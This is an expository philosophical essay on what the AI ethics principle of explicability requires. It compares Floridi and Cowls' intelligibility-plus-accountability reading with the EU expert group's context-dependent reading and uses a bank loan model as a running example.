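# What explicability requires of AI systems: intelligibility, accountability or flexible explanation

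## What explicability means and why its meaning is disputed

Explicability is the ethical principle that, roughly, people should be able to understand how AI systems work and someone should answer for what the systems do. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues introduced the principle under that name in *AI4People* (2018), adding it to four principles long used in medical ethics. An expert group advising the European Union, standards bodies and a number of philosophers have since adopted the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

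Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to help decide on loans. The model's developers gave a learning program the records of past applicants (income, age, home address, whether they repaid on time), and the program found patterns associated with repayment. The model now estimates the risk of lending to each new applicant. One applicant's estimate is high, and the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant wants to know why, and above all what to change before trying again. The loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation is justified before acting on it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, uses these two people to show that no single method suits everybody. The bank's managers decide whether the bank should rely on the model at all, though they may never see the applicant's file. Many of the supervisory guidelines that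 Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues reviewed for the Bank for International Settlements in *Managing explanations* (2025) call for boards and senior managers to understand their models well enough to challenge them. In the version of the case that Zednik discusses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a regulator needs to find out whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.

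Four roles recur in this literature. The developer builds the system, the user makes decisions with it, the decision-subject is the person those decisions are about, and the regulator oversees them all. The bank's managers count as indirect users, since they commission the model and supervise its use. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, stresses that one person can hold more than one role. Someone choosing a film from automatic recommendations, for example, is both user and decision-subject. Philosophers disagree about whether the developer needs an explanation too. Cheon thinks that a developer can build a reliable system without making it explicable. Zednik replies, in effect, that engineers who cannot tell which internal quantities connect the inputs to the output will struggle to correct the model when a lawyer finds discrimination in it. Zednik seems right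 about repairs, though this is compatible with Cheon's point about reliability.

### Why a learned model can be opaque

A programmer who writes lending rules by hand can read them to see how the system assesses an applicant. In machine learning, developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but the procedure sets the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). These parameters interact in non-linear ways, so a rise in income might sharply lower the estimated risk for one applicant and barely change it for another, depending on everything else in the file. A developer can therefore see every parameter and still not know why the model rated a particular applicant a bad risk. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

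Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three easily confused forms of opacity. The first is secrecy. The bank, or the firm that sold it the model, hides the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. Secrecy can affect banks too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The second form is lack of expertise. Most applicants cannot read code, so publishing it would help them little. The third is a mismatch between the high-dimensional statistics of machine learning and the way people make sense of things. The learning procedure adjusts many quantities together to fit the data, without favouring patterns that a person could put into words.

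Disclosure deals with secrecy, and education or a competent intermediary deals with lack of expertise, but neither removes the mismatch. Even if the bank published the model and hired excellent engineers to study it, they might still be unable to explain the refusal to the applicant in plain terms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention one estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at a time, while large language models have billions of parameters.

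Opacity is also relative to a person. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. Which elements matter depends on who is asking. A clerk who types in the applicant's details needs to know the format for a date of birth, while a developer needs to know the internal variables. Zednik argues that the applicant mostly needs neither and should look instead to the regularity in the world that the model tracks, such as people with low incomes repaying less often. I would hesitate to extend that to the regulator, who may have to examine the model's internals to find out which regularity it tracks.

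Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements a person cannot come to know at all. Even this limit is practical. It depends on time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce the number of systems that are essentially opaque. Whether anyone can explain a certain model therefore depends partly on the tools available at the time.

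### The four principles of bioethics

Explicability was added to four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beneficence is the duty to do good to the patient, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to let patients make informed and voluntary choices, and justice requires a fair distribution of treatment and other scarce goods.

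None of the four principles automatically overrides the others. Each is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics* gives the example of a patient with an acutely infected appendix. Surgery carries some risk, but a ruptured appendix is far more dangerous, so the surgeon operates. The weights can shift with the facts. An adult Jehovah's Witness who understands the consequences may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, and autonomy prevails. If parents refuse one for a ten-year-old child, a court may overrule them because the child's life weighs more than the parents' choice.

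The scheme has no procedure for settling such conflicts, as *Medical ethics*, an article in favour of the four principles, acknowledges. Users have to add detail to a principle until it fits the case (specification) and then decide how much it weighs against its rivals (balancing). *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) presents the objection that both steps depend on some theory of what is good and bad for people, which the four principles do not include.

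Cheon observes that Floridi and colleagues never made the moral status of explicability, their fifth principle, explicit. Cheon proposes to treat it as a prima facie duty too, one that applies where an algorithm's use is morally significant. The bank would then owe an explanation by default, and inconvenience would not excuse it from giving one. It would need a competing consideration, for instance that using a simpler model would lead it to misjudge many more applicants, or that a full explanation would expose other people's private data.

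### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the bank accepts that it owes the applicant an explanation. It still has to decide what sort of thing to hand over.

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps by which a system turns an input into an output. This would be easy if the model were a small decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions. One branch might lead from income below a certain line and a recent change of address to "high risk". In a deep neural network, layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and someone would have to work out what the intermediate layers compute and how the results combine into the estimate.

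Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for the output, without describing the steps that led to it. The applicant might learn that income raised the estimate most, home address raised it somewhat less, and age made almost no difference.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned 50% more and everything else had been the same. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that laypeople may find this more useful than a technical account, and it does at least point to something the applicant could do. But "You would have got the loan if you had been ten years older" gives the applicant nothing to act on, even if it is true.

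A reason-giving explanation sets out the considerations that counted for or against a decision, so that others can judge whether it was justified. The loan officer might say that the applicant's income arrives irregularly while repayments fall due every month, and that a clean credit record counted in the applicant's favour but did not make up for this. The applicant could then argue that the income is less irregular than it looks, or that the bank gives irregularity too much weight.

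Knowing the mechanism behind a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a good reason for it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for half a century although it remains uncertain why it works. A doctor can still give a good reason for prescribing it by pointing out that it has helped patients with similar symptoms, ideally with support from clinical trials. An engineer, by contrast, could trace every step in the loan model without establishing whether a home address should count against anyone.

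*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* includes a case that does not fit neatly into any one of the kinds. If the bank's records contain explanations that loan officers wrote for past decisions, a system can learn to produce new ones in the same form and language. These will read like reasons, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what actually produced the estimate. The same question arises for post-hoc explanations generally, which are produced after the fact for a model that was not designed for human understanding.

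If each party gets a separate explanation, the applicant and the regulator could receive accounts of the same refusal that cannot both be right. Methods that analysts run independently on the same model can yield incompatible descriptions of it, which *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) treats as a reason to maintain a single record of what people have learned about a model.

### Explicability, explainability, interpretability, transparency

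It helps to reserve the word "explicability" for the ethical principle, which concerns what people owe one another when they use AI, and to treat explainability and interpretability as properties of systems. A model is usually called explainable if somebody can account for its outputs, perhaps with extra tools, and interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings directly. Transparency concerns the availability of information, which can include who built the system, from what data and for what purpose. On at least one view, a bank with a perfectly explainable model would still fall short of explicability if nobody were willing to answer for the model's mistakes.

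Authors use these words inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, explainability answers "how" a system made a decision and interpretability answers "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign the two questions the other way round, and acknowledge the clash. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, treats explicability and explainability as interchangeable, though it says the second is not a commonly accepted word in British English. But it then defines explainability as a property of an AI system and explicability as a property of an action. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, uses "rationale explanation"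 for both mechanistic explanation, which covers how a system's components transform inputs into outputs, and reason-giving explanation, which covers the understandable reasons that someone should pass on to the person affected.

Some of this is only untidy wording, but the choice of words can also narrow what is demanded. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue that debate about AI has recast transparency as a requirement to explain outputs. A bank could meet that requirement by explaining every refusal, without ever disclosing who commissioned the model or what its developers were told to aim for.

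Research on robot planning uses "explicability" for behaviour that matches an observer's expectations, which is a different subject.

### The readings in dispute

Clearer terms would not end the disagreement over explicability. Cheon lists what remains unsettled: the principle's moral status, its purpose, the people to whom a system should be explicable and the kind of explanation that would satisfy them. Some writers hold that the purpose of explicability is to serve trust, and others that it is to serve human autonomy. Cheon argues that it does both, giving decision-subjects grounds for warranted trust and supporting the autonomy of the users who make the decisions.

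Floridi and colleagues give the combined reading, in which explicability requires both intelligibility and accountability. A given audience must be able to understand how the system works, and identifiable people or organisations must answer for it and bear the consequences.

The flexible reading comes from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Under this reading, what explicability requires depends on the context and on the harm a wrong output could do. When no explanation is possible, other measures may serve instead: traceability (records from which people can reconstruct the system's data, design and actions), auditability (someone other than the maker can examine the system) and clear communication about what the system can do. A system can therefore meet these requirements without a mechanistic explanation.

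Some people doubt that AI needs a principle of explicability. According to Buijsman, Scott Robbins argues that the duty to explain applies to important decisions, not to algorithms as such. Robbins also argues that people who already know which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

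## Explicability as intelligibility plus accountability

Floridi and colleagues arrived at the combined reading by comparing published lists of principles for AI. They wrote for AI4People, a project that the European institute Atomium-EISMD launched in February 2018 to develop recommendations for a "Good AI Society". Several organisations had already published principles by then, and the project's scientific committee, twelve experts chaired by Floridi, chose to synthesise them instead of writing a new list.

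### Six documents and 47 principles

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference backed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The University of Montreal announced a declaration on responsible AI that November, and in December the engineers' association IEEE published the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, with contributions from 250 people. In the spring of 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, published a statement, and a committee of the British House of Lords published five principles. The sixth document was the Partnership on AI's list of tenets. The Partnership's members include companies, researchers and civil society organisations.

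*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) counts 47 principles across these documents. The total excludes five of Asilomar's 23 principles because those five deal with the conduct of research, and it includes only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar still supplies 18 of the 47.

Most of the 47 fit under the four principles of bioethics. Privacy, which five of the six documents list as a principle, went under non-maleficence, and shared prosperity went under justice. One demand had no obvious home in bioethics. According to Floridi and colleagues, all six documents refer to a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold those decisions to account. The documents use different words for it, and the two papers do not report them identically:

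| Document | Word reported in 2018 | Word reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | transparency | transparency |
| Montreal | none given | none given |
| IEEE | transparency, accountability | transparency, accountability |
| EGE | accountability | transparency |
| House of Lords | intelligibility | intelligibility |
| Partnership on AI | understandable and interpretable | understandable and interpretable |

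Only IEEE's labels name both intelligibility and accountability, while most of the documents' labels name one or the other. The principles behind the labels give somewhat more support for combining the two. As Cheon points out, "transparency" at Asilomar included being able to find out why a system caused harm, and it required that a competent human authority could audit the explanation when a system took part in a judicial decision. That is already close to accountability. The Montreal declaration tells developers to take responsibility for working against the risks of their innovations, but Floridi and colleagues quote this under non-maleficence. Floridi and Cowls nonetheless mark Montreal as containing explicability, and they do not explain why the EGE's word changed. The joint demand is a reasonable synthesis of the six texts, but finding it in all of them took some interpretation.

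Floridi and Cowls also find the five principles in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group and in an OECD recommendation that 42 countries adopted. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of independent agreement, because Floridi was a member of the expert group, and he and Cowls describe the guidelines as having largely adopted their framework and then influenced the OECD. They acknowledge that their six documents all came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from other perspectives.

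### How explicability enables the other four principles

Besides the comparison, Floridi and colleagues give another reason for adding a fifth principle. In medicine, a doctor prescribes a treatment and a patient receives it. They ask whether people are the doctor or the patient in relation to AI, and answer that it depends on the person and the occasion. A small part of humanity designs systems that change the daily lives of almost everyone else, and those systems are often unintelligible to all but experts. The people affected therefore cannot tell whether anybody is respecting the other four principles. Explicability is supposed to fix this, which is why Floridi and colleagues describe it as enabling the other four.

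The first two principles, beneficence and non-maleficence, require people to understand what good or harm an AI system is doing to society, and in which ways. The bank in the loan example would want to know how many applicants it refuses who would have repaid, and whether they are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. It could learn much of this by studying outcomes, without looking inside the model.

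The words "in which ways" matter because outcomes can mislead. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited a model that estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the records because patients with asthma had gone into intensive care and received especially aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the estimates to decide whom to send home would have sent home the people who needed that treatment most. Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would presumably not have revealed the danger, because those records would have shown the same pattern. Someone had to notice what the model had learned about asthma and know enough medicine to find it suspicious.

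Autonomy requires a different sort of knowledge. Floridi and colleagues think that when people use AI, they willingly give up some power to decide, but should keep the power to choose which decisions to give up and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To choose sensibly between a person and a system, they need to know how the system would act in the person's place. If the bank's managers know that the model works well for salaried applicants and badly for freelancers, they can let it handle the salaried applicants and leave the freelancers to loan officers. They also need to keep watching the model so that they can take a decision back if it starts to go wrong.

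The 2018 paper argues that, for AI to be just, people must be able to hold the technology accountable for a bad outcome or, more accurately, the people and organisations that develop and deploy it. Doing so would require "some understanding of why this outcome arose". Suppose the bank wrongly refuses an applicant. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the bank should answer for the error. If the supplier trained the model on records in which loan officers had marked down a certain district for years, the supplier may bear much of the responsibility. The refusal letter would be the same in both cases. Until someone finds out what went wrong, the applicant does not know who is responsible, and the bank and the supplier can each blame the other.

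This step makes accountability depend at least partly on intelligibility, but how much is vague. Floridi and Cowls revised the sentence in 2019, changing "some understanding" to "adequate understanding", the negative outcome to a serious one, and the purpose to knowing whom to hold accountable. The revised version requires more understanding in fewer cases. Neither version specifies how much understanding is enough, and other writers dispute whether anyone can properly answer for a system that nobody understands.

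Floridi and colleagues also see accountability as depending on whether people believe AI systems can be understood. They warn of a "black box" mentality, in which people regard AI systems as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control. Their everyday examples are decisions about parole and creditworthiness. A loan officer who believes no one could know why the model refused an applicant has an excuse not to ask. On this view, the belief that a system is opaque does harm even when it is exaggerated, because people stop taking responsibility for the outcome.

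The argument is convincing as a case for knowing more about AI systems, but less so as a case for always answering "how does it work?" in an engineer's sense. The bank can measure the effects of its refusals with statistics and learn how the model would act by trying it on many applications. It can sometimes trace a wrongful refusal to a typing error without examining the model's internals. The pneumonia model shows that such methods can fail, so mechanistic explanation will sometimes be necessary, but the enabling argument does not show that it always is.

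The combined reading perhaps looks most natural in medicine, where Herzog defended it in 2022 in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*. Herzog prefers "explicability" to "explainability" because the word covers both communicating information effectively and doing so in a way that lets people use the system accountably. If a system shows its grounds for recommending a treatment, a physician can disagree with them and choose another treatment. The physician can also discuss the grounds with the patient, who may prefer an option that better fits their life. Herzog expects this to strengthen patients' autonomy and make them more likely to follow the treatment. Explanations can also connect medical practice with research, which is an epistemic benefit.

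In Herzog's argument, explanations do more than help to assign blame. The physician uses the explanation before anything has gone wrong, and is accountable for the decision partly because they were able to reject the recommendation. This assumes that the explanation gives the actual grounds for the recommendation. Otherwise, the physician is evaluating grounds that didn't produce it.

### What AI4People recommended

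Recommendations 4 to 7 of the twenty in AI4People show more concretely what Floridi and colleagues wanted. Recommendation 4 calls for a framework to make AI systems more explicable when they take "socially significant decisions". The framework centres on individuals' ability to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially after unwanted consequences. Floridi and colleagues expect different industries to need different frameworks, and want professional associations to help write them with experts in science, business, law and ethics. So reading explicability as intelligibility plus accountability left room for context from the beginning, but it did not offer substitutes for the explanation itself.

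Recommendation 5 calls for procedures and computer systems that allow judges to scrutinise algorithmic decisions. This might include making companies disclose commercially sensitive information in intellectual property litigation. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for example to national security, the recommendation suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a system applied the same model to every case while keeping the model secret.

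That suggestion does not quite fit the definition of explicability, because a zero-knowledge proof can give a court good grounds for believing something about a system without necessarily helping the court understand it. The suggestion is evidently based on the idea that verification could sometimes take the place of disclosure.

Recommendation 6 calls for audits that look for unwanted consequences such as unfair bias. It also proposes a "solidarity mechanism", developed with insurers for instance, to deal with severe risks in sectors that use a lot of AI. Recommendation 7 calls for redress, meaning a reliable and widely accessible way to remedy or compensate for harm, which would have to include a clear allocation of accountability to people or organisations. It cites aerospace as an industry that handles unwanted consequences thoroughly, and lists several possible measures: an AI ombudsperson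 to ensure that suspect systems are audited, a guided complaints process similar to a freedom of information request, and compulsory liability insurance for certain kinds of AI. Insurers would charge more for less reliable systems, so the price of a product would reflect its reliability.

The refused applicant could first ask the bank for an explanation, then complain to the ombudsperson if the explanation looked wrong, and an audit might show that the model had treated many other people the same way. Under the recommendations, redress is meant to rely on the framework for intelligibility in recommendation 4, so intelligibility comes before accountability, as in the enabling argument. Yet compulsory insurance could presumably pay the applicant without anyone discovering why the model erred, as long as the policy covered that kind of loss. The recommendations do not settle whether compensation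 without an explanation would count as accountability.

### What the text leaves open

It is unclear what would count as an answer to "how does it work?". The bank could tell the applicant that a program learned from past loans to estimate risk. It could describe which inputs usually matter most, explain what led to this particular refusal, or provide the parameters and explain what each layer of the network computes. Each of these answers the question at some level. The phrase "decision-making process" in recommendation 4 does little to narrow the options, since it could refer to the model's computation or to the bank's whole procedure, including what the loan officer did with the estimate.

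Floridi and Cowls made some progress on this in 2019 by specifying that intelligibility is for both non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and experts, such as product designers or engineers. One document could hardly serve both audiences, so a bank that followed them would have to prepare at least two. But naming the audiences does not determine what each should be able to do with the explanation. An applicant might repeat the bank's explanation correctly and still not know whether to contest the refusal.

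The principle can therefore support very demanding interpretations. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites Floridi and Cowls and concludes that explicability requires reasoning whose structure people can inspect, and that a summary produced afterwards is not enough. Leonelli proposes placing a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, between a language model and the decision. For a claim to state benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income, residency and employment status from the documents, and the network would do the reasoning. A claimant could then dispute a particular variable or link. Leonelli has not built the system and regards the translation from language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. Floridi and Cowls never made Leonelli's standard a condition of explicability, and an institution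 that adopted it today would have to do without many of the systems that the 2018 recommendations were meant to govern.

Floridi's recent work moves towards finer distinctions. The subtitle of Buttaboni and Floridi's *A Regulatory Taxonomy of AI Opacity in the EU* (2026) lists transparency, traceability, interpretability and explainability as concepts to rethink. Leonelli cites the paper and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in arguing that a list of influential inputs does not show whether the reasoning behind a prediction is defensible.

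Regulators face this difficulty as well as philosophers. According to *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), even the most detailed regulatory frameworks don't fully specify what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions. Treating transparency as a property of a system in isolation leads to token disclosure that serves no particular purpose. For example, a bank might publish the same technical document for applicants, loan officers and supervisors.

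Floridi and colleagues also do not specify whether a system always needs both intelligibility and accountability. Their definition of explicability incorporates both, which suggests that it does. But people may want to understand a harmless system that nobody needs to answer for, and a company might accept full liability for a system it cannot explain. The definition leaves unclear whether such cases partly satisfy the principle or violate it.

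It is also unclear how binding the principle is. The paper calls on designers to build all five principles into the default practices of AI, and it describes explicability as especially important. Cheon notes that this could be read as a strict requirement for all machine learning, as a recommendation to prefer explicable systems, or as the claim that using an inexplicable system is wrong in certain contexts. A strict requirement would forbid a highly accurate but opaque diagnostic system, while a recommendation would let the bank ignore the applicant's request whenever answering it was expensive.

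### Cheon's answers

Cheon proposes a prima facie duty, which lies between these extremes, and gives several examples of what could override it. In an emergency, responders may not have time to wait for a detailed explanation. Fairness can also conflict with explicability, since a simple model that everyone can follow may rely on a variable that closely tracks race or gender. For Cheon, the legitimacy of any such trade-off depends on whether the people affected by the decisions accept or consent to it. People can hardly consent to a less explicable system without knowing something about what it does and what they are giving up, so even a justified exception seems to require some explanation.

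The duty applies only to morally significant uses. Cheon focuses on systems that directly assess people's capacities, character or other properties in ways that affect their lives, such as those used in sentencing, hiring and predictive policing. Nobody has a duty to make AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, explicable, and normally nobody has a duty to make a spam filter explicable either. This limit resembles the restriction to "socially significant decisions" in recommendation 4 but is somewhat more definite. The boundary is still unclear, because Cheon does not mean the examples to be exhaustive and also discusses systems that diagnose disease, which assess a person's body more than their character.

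Several parties share the duty. Developers bear it most directly because only they can make the algorithm explicable. The managers who commission the system ought to demand explicability from the developers, and regulators ought to make sure that the managers get it. In the loan case, the bank could not then excuse itself by saying that its supplier delivered an opaque model, because it should have asked for a different one or had a good reason not to.

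Cheon argues that explicability is owed both to the people who make decisions with the system and to the people they make decisions about, for different reasons. For decision-makers, the reason is autonomy. Suppose a system diagnoses a patient with skin cancer without giving an explanation, and the doctor does not know when the system is reliable. Even if the system is more accurate than doctors are on average, this doctor has no good basis for accepting or rejecting its output in this case. Cheon asks how such a doctor could be responsible to the patient. The example connects intelligibility and accountability more closely than the 2018 paper did, because the doctor needs to understand the system in order to answer for using it.

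Cheon argues that decision-subjects need explicability for warranted trust, meaning trust they have good grounds for. Floridi and colleagues had called explicability a critical tool for building public trust, but a company can build trust that its product does not deserve. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, Cheon distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the fact that people can feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when their trust fails. The philosopher Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person must be competent and must also treat the fact that others are counting on them as a compelling reason to act accordingly. A loan model might be competent, but it cannot care that an applicant is counting on it. Cheon therefore takes the object of trust to be the whole arrangement of model, developers, operators and rules. Applicants expect that arrangement to be fair as well as accurate,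 and Cheon thinks they cannot have good grounds for trusting it if nobody can discover the basis of its decisions.

Cheon's own comparison with medicines raises a possible objection to this argument. Cheon accepts that people can justifiably trust a pill whose mechanism is unknown, provided that tests have shown it to be safe and effective and people know when to take it. Cheon holds that similar tests would not be enough for a loan model, because due process matters there and a model can predict repayment accurately while still counting something against an applicant that it should not. This seems right, but it shows only that someone must be able to examine the grounds of the decision, not that the applicant must. A competent regulator who examined them and reported honestly might give the applicant quite good reason to trust the model. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) departs further from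 Cheon. It argues that people can trust a model they cannot explain so long as it is justifiable, which requires good reasons for its decisions but not an account of what led the system to make them.

Robbins, by contrast, thinks explanations should go only to decision-makers. A loan applicant who is told that the bank refused because of a high debt-to-income ratio may not know whether that is a fair reason, so the explanation gives the applicant no control over the decision. Cheon replies that this shows only that an explanation may not be enough. The applicant also needs background knowledge, but cannot begin to assess the reason without learning what it was. Cheon adds that control was never the only purpose of explanations, and that Robbins mentions in a footnote people's interest in contesting errors or learning what to change, but does not pursue its implications.

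Cheon leaves to a separate article the question of which kinds of explanation would satisfy the duty. He conjectures, however, that decision-makers may need objectual understanding, meaning a grasp of how the model works as a whole, including its capabilities and limitations, while decision-subjects may need a causal or counterfactual explanation of the particular decision. If that is correct, the refused applicant could receive everything owed without learning how the model works in general. Floridi and Cowls, who explicitly wanted intelligibility for patients and customers, would then have to accept that it is often better for those people to ask why the system refused them than how it works.

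## Explicability as a requirement that varies with context

The European Commission's expert group took the word "explicability" from Floridi and colleagues, and its draft guidelines of December 2018 also adopted most of their idea. The final guidelines of April 2019 added an exception for systems whose outputs nobody can explain. The flexible reading is based on that exception and on the sentence after it, which makes the whole requirement depend on context.

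### The 2019 passage

The group presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission. Its paragraph on explicability requires that processes be transparent, that organisations communicate openly what a system can do and what it is for, and that decisions be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group argues that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

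A bank could meet the first two demands with any model by publishing what the model estimates, how often the estimates are wrong and when a loan officer steps in. Only the demand for explainable decisions depends on the type of model the bank chooses, and it is the only demand the group qualified.

The group then concedes that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these black boxes, developers may have to adopt "other explicability measures", such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities. The word "other" implies that explanation is one explicability measure among several, so a bank that keeps good records and submits to audits complies with the principle by different means. On the combined reading, the same bank would fall short of the principle,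 perhaps excusably.

These measures are acceptable only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. A bank can hardly show that its refusals do not discriminate without finding out something about the grounds for them. This condition may therefore require part of the inquiry that the exception had waived.

Finally, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. The group contrasts a poor shopping recommendation, which raises little ethical concern, with an assessment of whether to release a prisoner on parole. This scale measures the harm done by errors, but an accurate risk estimate can still unfairly count a parole applicant's neighbourhood against them. The group also does not say clearly what should happen when the stakes are high and the model is a black box,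 where the scale calls for more explicability but the exception for black-box models permits less explanation.

### What changed from the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contained no such exception. Under the heading "Operate transparently", it required AI systems to be "auditable, comprehensible and intelligible" to people with different levels of expertise. A footnote credits Floridi and colleagues with the concept of explicability but defines it as intelligibility plus explainability.

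| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems must be comprehensible and intelligible | Decisions must be explainable to the extent possible |
| Auditability | Necessary alongside intelligibility | Can stand in for an explanation |
| Black boxes | No exception | Other measures, if the system respects fundamental rights |
| Why it matters | Trust and informed consent | Trust and the ability to contest decisions |
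| Accountability | Part of the principle, and also a separate requirement | A separate requirement |
| Context | Discussed elsewhere in the document | Part of the principle |

The change to auditability is the most important. In the draft, an auditor's access to a system was in addition to people's ability to understand it, but the final version allows this access to replace some of that understanding. The group had acknowledged in the draft that records cannot always show why a system reached a decision, but wrote that they can show how the decision came about, which helps people work out what went wrong. In the loan case, the records might show which version of the model produced the estimate, what data the bank fed into it and whether the loan officer overrode it. They would reveal a mistyped income, but might not show why a correctly typed one counted for so little.

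Replacing consent with contestation was probably an improvement. The draft called explicability a precondition for informed consent and then told organisations to seek informed consent to achieve explicability, which is circular. Loan applicants can also rarely refuse consent if every bank uses a similar model, but they can dispute a decision.

The draft already treated explicability as dependent on context. It distinguished systems that recommend songs from systems that recommend critical medical treatments, and it acknowledged that the right way to ensure explicability depends heavily on the system, its use and its effects on people. It treated accountability the same way. If a system misreads a medical claim and wrongly denies reimbursement, money may be an adequate remedy, but a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money. The phrase "to the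 extent possible" was also already in the draft, in advice to design systems so that people can trace individual decisions back to their inputs. In April, the group moved these qualifications from the surrounding guidance into the principle itself.

The group had good reason to do so, because the draft was close to inconsistent. It said that nobody could call a system trustworthy without being able to understand why it behaved as it did, but the same passage described this as an open challenge for neural networks, which could misclassify a school bus as an ostrich after small changes to the data. Taken literally, the two statements would have ruled out neural networks in a document meant to encourage Europeans to adopt AI. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft before it published the final version.

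### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who cite the guidelines to resist demands for explanation may be making the weak claim that explicability does not always require a mechanistic explanation, or the strong claim that it never does.

The 2019 passage clearly supports the weak claim. A case for the strong claim would have to start from the kind of explanation the group mentions, which concerns the input factors behind an output. That sounds more like feature attribution than an account of the model's internal steps. If the group wanted only this kind of explanation, a developer could fully satisfy the principle without knowing how the model computes anything.

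But the rest of the guidelines count against this. The European Commission's summary extends transparency to the data, the system and the business model, and calls for explanations adapted to the stakeholder concerned. An engineer repairing a discriminatory model is a stakeholder, and an explanation adapted to them may well have to describe the model's internals. The draft defined explainability as the ability to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by which a system makes decisions. In the final version, the group softened its demands for cases where such an account is unavailable, but nothing in that version makes the account irrelevant when somebody has a use for it.

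### Pleading impossibility

One worry is that any developer can now say that explanation is impossible and move on to the substitutes. If the bank buys a neural network when a small decision tree would have done nearly as well, it is responsible for the resulting opacity.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote two earlier proposals that take opposite approaches to systems that cannot be explained. The House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. If this was not yet possible, as with deep neural networks, deployment might have to wait. IEEE wanted overseers to have access to a system's logic and rules if possible, and otherwise wanted developers to find other ways to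 uphold the values of transparency. The expert group's exception is much closer to IEEE's approach.

The worry is justified as a criticism of the wording. "Not always possible" could mean that nobody can explain this particular model, or that no explainable model could do the job acceptably. A company can make the first true by choosing an opaque model. The guidelines do not specify which meaning the group intended. They are also not legally binding, and the group's 2020 assessment list is a checklist that developers and deployers apply to themselves, so an outsider may never examine a company's claim that explanation was not possible.

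A defender of the flexible reading can fix this and keep the exception. Under Cheon's prima facie duty, the bank would have to show that it had looked for an explainable model and that using one would have had serious drawbacks. The excuse should also expire as tools for analysing models improve, so a bank that gave up on explaining its model in 2019 ought to try again now.

### London on unexplained medicines

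So far, the exception looks like a reluctant concession to the limits of what engineers can do. The philosopher Alex John London defends it more ambitiously in a 2019 argument that Cheon discusses. London argues that in medicine, people often know that something works long before they know why, and that insisting on an explanation can make treatment worse.

London compares medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows how materials, loads and designs affect a bridge, and can therefore explain to a client why some features are negotiable and others are not. Not every expert can be expected to explain as much, because the causes involved in engineering are unusually well understood. Doctors rarely understand the relevant causes as well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other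 illnesses by drawing on experience they may be unable to put into words.

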